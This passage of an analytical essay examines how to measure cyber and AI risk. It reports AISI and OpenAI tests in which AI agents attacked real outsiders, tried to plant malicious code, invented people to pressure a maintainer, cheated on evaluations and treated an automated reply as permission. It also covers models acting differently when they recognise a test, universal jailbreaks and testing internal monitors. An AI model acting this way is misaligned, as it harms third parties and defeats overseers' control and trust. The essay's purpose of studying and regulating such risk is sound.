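Losses rose even as detection times fell. The research firm Cyentia found that a typical company was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as in 2008, and that the median loss per incident was 15.2 times as high. Fast detection may still help, since losses could have risen even further without it, and companies may report more than they used to. But Healey notes that shorter detection times have also pushed criminals towards simpler attacks that they can carry out quickly. If a gang needs three days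 instead of three weeks, it can do the same damage despite being detected sooner.

A single company's average detection time can rise even when it gets better at finding intruders. Suppose a company detects nine intrusions in a year, each after two days. It then buys a better tool, which uncovers a tenth intruder who has been there for 400 days. Its average detection time rises from 2 days to almost 42. If it had never found the tenth intruder, its average would have stayed at 2 days. Using the median would avoid the jump.

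Containment is a separate measure from detection, and a good containment score can hide slow detection. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI agents it was testing had been attacking outsiders, and it stopped them within about an hour. The attacks had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Hiring the intruder

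A regulator can measure detection time accurately if it knows when the intruder got in, and the simplest way to know that is to arrange the intrusion. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires something close to this. Firms whose failure could disrupt the financial system must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Specialists work out which criminals or governments might target the firm, then spend at least 12 weeks attacking its live systems using those attackers' methods. Only a few of the firm's staff know about the test, so the rest respond as they would to real intruders.

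DORA sets no pass mark for the test. The firm has to plan fixes for the weaknesses the testers find, and the authority certifies that the test met the legal requirements. The testing duty is therefore a process control, although it produces better evidence than an auditor would get by reading a security policy.

One test every three years provides too little data to rank firms, but each test contains many attempted steps. Isles and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Enterprise Cybersecurity Measurement*, proposed scoring the steps separately. They start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Testing software tries the relevant techniques on a sample of a company's machines and records whether the defences worked. A minor technique might count for 3 points and a serious one for 12, and the total becomes something like a credit score.

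Adding up points works better for scoring borrowers than for scoring networks. Suppose a test includes 20 minor techniques and five serious ones, with each group worth 60 points in total. A company that blocks every minor technique but no serious ones scores 60 out of 120, the same as a company that blocks every serious technique but no minor ones. An attacker needs only one technique to work, and all five serious ones would work against the first company.

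The testers' skill also affects the result, because a weak team makes a company look strong. If DORA set a pass mark, firms would have a reason to seek lenient testers and narrow scenarios, though the authority has some control over both. Regulators could still use the results without grading firms, for instance by publishing the median number of hours before defenders noticed the testers, across all the tests in a sector that year. This figure would cover intruders who try to stay hidden.

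### Are defenders gaining?

Healey and Jain combine detection time with many other national indicators, which they sort into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Several of the vulnerability indicators have improved. Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws, found that the share of applications free of the best-known serious web flaws rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025. Cobalt, which companies hire to test their defences, reported that its clients' median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

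For some indicators, it is hard to tell which direction is good. Google found that attackers took 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and only five in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as progress because they think faster patching forces attackers to hurry. It could equally mean that attackers have become better at exploiting flaws, and five days is still far less than the 37 that Cobalt's clients take to fix them. A rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws is also ambiguous, because known flaws may no longer work or attackers may be finding more new ones.

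Healey and Jain propose stating in advance what defenders should see if they are winning, and trusting a trend more when sources with different data agree on it. They admit that much of the data has problems and describe the project as public policy rather than science. Their standard is reasonable for judging whether a national strategy is working, but it would be too loose for fining a company. Most of the indicators also describe the whole internet rather than individual companies.

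### Ten runs out of 122

AI regulators can count unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are closer to the event they fear. Some of these actions are precursors to a serious loss of control. The natural measure is the number of unauthorised actions per hour of agent operation.

Hours alone are a poor denominator for incident rates, because what matters is how much time a model spends with both a motive and an opportunity to attack. After its models got into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. That is fewer than one incident per two million transcripts, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. If only 10,000 of them came from hard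 hacking tasks with a live connection, the rate for such tasks would be one in 2,500.

AISI's incident came from that kind of task. Across 122 runs, AISI asked seven models to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

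Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. By the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, the 95 percent interval is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Dividing the runs by model gives a very different picture:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9 percent | 11.4 to 35.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9 percent | 0.5 to 14.5 |
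| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 8.0 |
| **All seven** | 122 | 10 | 8.2 percent | 4.5 to 14.4 |

The overall figure of 8.2 percent depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. If every model had been given the same number of runs and its behaviour hadn't changed, the figure would have been about 3.4 percent. So 8.2 percent doesn't describe any single model or the mix of models that the public uses.

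The interval is also too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI catalogued 19 actions but traced most to a single sustained line of activity. A regulator could defend counting 19 events, 10, or only a few.

Nobody can work out the rate in ordinary use by scaling the figure down, either. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and deliberately given the agents internet access. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several that they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. Ordinary users get models with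 the filters on and rarely ask them to break into a network. But they also give agents email accounts, payment details and months to work, which AISI didn't.

Comparisons of misbehaviour rates between models also depend on whether the rate is measured per run or per hour. In a later AISI test, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A rate per run would give the slower model nearly three times as long to misbehave, while a rate per hour would make it look better than it should if most misbehaviour happens at one difficult step.

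### One model, four rates

AISI then recreated this kind of incident in a simulation to test whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the outside world, so the agents couldn't harm anyone. AISI again switched off the filters.

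GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

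With these results, Sol has at least four published rates of going out of bounds:

| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned action on the real internet (AISI) | 2.9 percent | Mythos 5: 20.9 percent |
| Runs with a completed supply-chain attack in simulation (AISI) | 6.3 percent | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2 percent |
| Runs with attempted cheating in cyber evaluations (AISI) | 12.6 percent | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8 percent |
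| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48 percent | GPT-6 Astra: 0 percent |

The cheating figures come from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. This definition covers much more than attacks on strangers. The last row comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

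Astra behaves far better than Sol in OpenAI's test but much worse in AISI's. Both results could be right, because a model might respect a clearly marked target nearly every time and still do something drastic when a task seems impossible. But Astra would have passed with a perfect score under a rule that let each developer choose its own test. Socket, a security company, criticised OpenAI's announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although OpenAI did describe them in the technical document it published alongside.

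### What a model is able to do

A low score on a good capability test is reassuring because a model can't carry out an attack beyond its abilities, however badly it behaves, but a high score shows only that the attack is possible.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol did not succeed in any run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off.

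This warning came late. Scores went from zero to 100 percent between one model and its successor, so a regulator watching the success rate would have seen no gradual rise. Now that two models have reached the top, the rate can't distinguish future models either. The cost of a success still can, because it can keep falling. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

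The test also left out much of what protects a real company, including human defenders watching the network. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

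Other tests give the same models less dramatic results. On a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra beat Sol at three levels of difficulty but left most of the medium and hard problems unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Scores depend on how much computing the tester allows, and AISI has found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

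METR tries to put such results on a single scale with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

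Neither way of scoring is obviously correct. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but a regulator worried about what a model might do against its developer's wishes should also want to measure its skill at stealing answers. A rule that used time horizons would have to specify the scoring method. METR already considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

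### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. AI models may also behave better when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. The training sharply reduced covert actions. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely.

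To see how that affects an indicator, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs it treats as real and in 1 percent of the runs it treats as likely tests.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| Measured rate of misbehaviour | 5.5 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Rate when it thinks the situation is real | 10 percent | 10 percent |

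The measured rate falls by about two-thirds, and nothing has improved outside the laboratory.

Recognizing a test could also push the rate up. A model that takes a hacking exercise for a game may do things it would avoid if the victims seemed real. AISI said this kind of awareness was the main limitation of its Astra results, and it couldn't establish whether the agents in its July incident recognized that they were dealing with real people. Because the bias may go in either direction, a regulator can't correct for it just by adding a safety margin to the score.

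It is hard to disguise a test from an AI agent. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent in an isolated environment after trying to remove identifying clues. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for requiring developers to count precursors in ordinary use instead.

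### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

Testers can measure safeguards by how long an expert needs to get past them. AISI tries to find a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that gets past a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Its experts needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

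The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is easy to understand and fairly hard to fake, provided that outsiders do the testing. But the figure holds only until somebody finds a better method. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, a safeguard that once took an expert a day to break may take a beginner very little effort, even though the developer has changed nothing.

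An attacker can also avoid the safeguards by using another model. AISI found that two leading models that anyone can download and modify were about as good at hacking as the closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, strong safeguards on a closed model give defenders several months to prepare. That delay is useful, but it is much less protection than one might infer from the hours-to-jailbreak figure.

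This is one reason to judge capabilities and safeguards together. Simeon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers set indicators in pairs. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the protections work. Once the risk indicator passed a set level, the control indicator would have to reach a matching level, chosen to keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance.

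The arithmetic behind a pair might look like this. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model for a serious attack, 1 percent of them get past the safeguards, and half of those succeed:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 attacks a year

If a new model guarantees success to anyone who gets past its safeguards, the developer has to halve the share of people who get past them, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, to keep the total number of successes at five. A regulator therefore needs to look at both capability and safeguards, because it would forbid a well-protected model if it looked only at the capability score, and would not notice that last year's standard is no longer enough if it looked only at the safeguards.

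The thresholds in companies' own policies also link abilities to protections, but they mostly describe the protections in words. Campos and colleagues would require numbers for both. However, nobody knows how many people attempt attacks, and testers' success rate at getting past safeguards may be far from that of real criminals. If the true number of attempts is 100,000, the same two scores would allow 500 attacks.

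### What would show that an indicator works?

To establish that an indicator is linked to harm, somebody has to record the indicator first and the harm afterwards, from separate sources, along with the exposure. Cyber insurers are well placed to do this because they can measure each policyholder's detection time at the start of the year and see who has claimed by the end. Suppose 4 percent of slow detectors and 2 percent of fast ones make a claim in a year. Using the formula for comparing two groups, a study would need about 1,140 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An insurer or a national regulator could collect data on that many firms, but would still have to adjust for each firm's size and how heavily attackers target it. DORA's tests could supply detection times for large banks, but there are too few large banks to reach that sample size quickly.

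For AI, researchers could check whether models that misbehave more in tests also misbehave more in use. This would require consistent counts of smaller incidents in both settings, not a catastrophe. Chance alone would rank four models in the same order in both settings one time in 24, and five models one time in 120. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so a match would be weaker evidence than it would be for independent models, but within a couple of years the evidence would still be much better than it is now.

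An easier way to check AISI's simulation is to compare how often Mythos 5 and Sol misbehave in it. On the real internet, the share of runs with misbehavior was about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for Sol. If the simulation is a good stand-in, Mythos 5 should also misbehave far more often than Sol in simulated runs.

Neither check would show that small transgressions predict very large ones. That claim rests on an argument about mechanisms, as it does at a refinery. A severe loss of control would probably involve deception and evasion, so the argument is stronger for an agent that deceives people and evades monitoring to finish a task than for one that uploads a file without asking. Giving both kinds of incident the same weight in a count would therefore repeat BP's mistake.

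### What would a rule need?

Suppose a regulator limits serious unauthorised actions to one per 100,000 agent-hours. A developer running 1,000 agents around the clock accumulates a million hours in six weeks, so the limit allows it ten events in that time. A developer exactly at the limit would exceed ten quite often by chance, so the regulator might act only at 16 or more, which such a developer would reach about 5 percent of the time. A developer with twice the permitted rate would reach 16 about 84 percent of the time, so six weeks of data would give the regulator better evidence than fifty pipeline operators could produce in a lifetime.

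The calculation assumes that events are independent, but the actions of copies of one model are not. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the regulator counts each agent as an event, the developer breaks the limit many times over in one weekend, but if it counts the whole attack as one event, the attack barely affects the rate. The regulator therefore has to define an event by its common cause and grade it by severity. It also has to define an agent-hour and stop developers from lowering the rate by adding millions of hours of harmless work.

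As in cybersecurity, a developer that looks less carefully will report fewer events. An AI regulator could estimate how many events a developer misses by secretly planting unauthorised actions in its logs and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 60 percent and the developer reports 12 real events, the true number is probably nearer 20. It could be higher, because planted events may be easier to spot than real ones. The skills for such tests exist, since AISI already has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to see what they miss.

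Developers would still have a reason to hide their findings if every report brought a fine. Aviation's promise of leniency for those who report suggests that regulators could penalise concealment heavily and respond to a high count with an inspection or stronger safeguards. If regulators used test scores, an outside body would have to choose the tests, keep some secret, fix the computing budget and decide beforehand how to score cheating.

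The limits would also need an expiry date. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A pass mark set for AI agents in 2025 would be at least as outdated.
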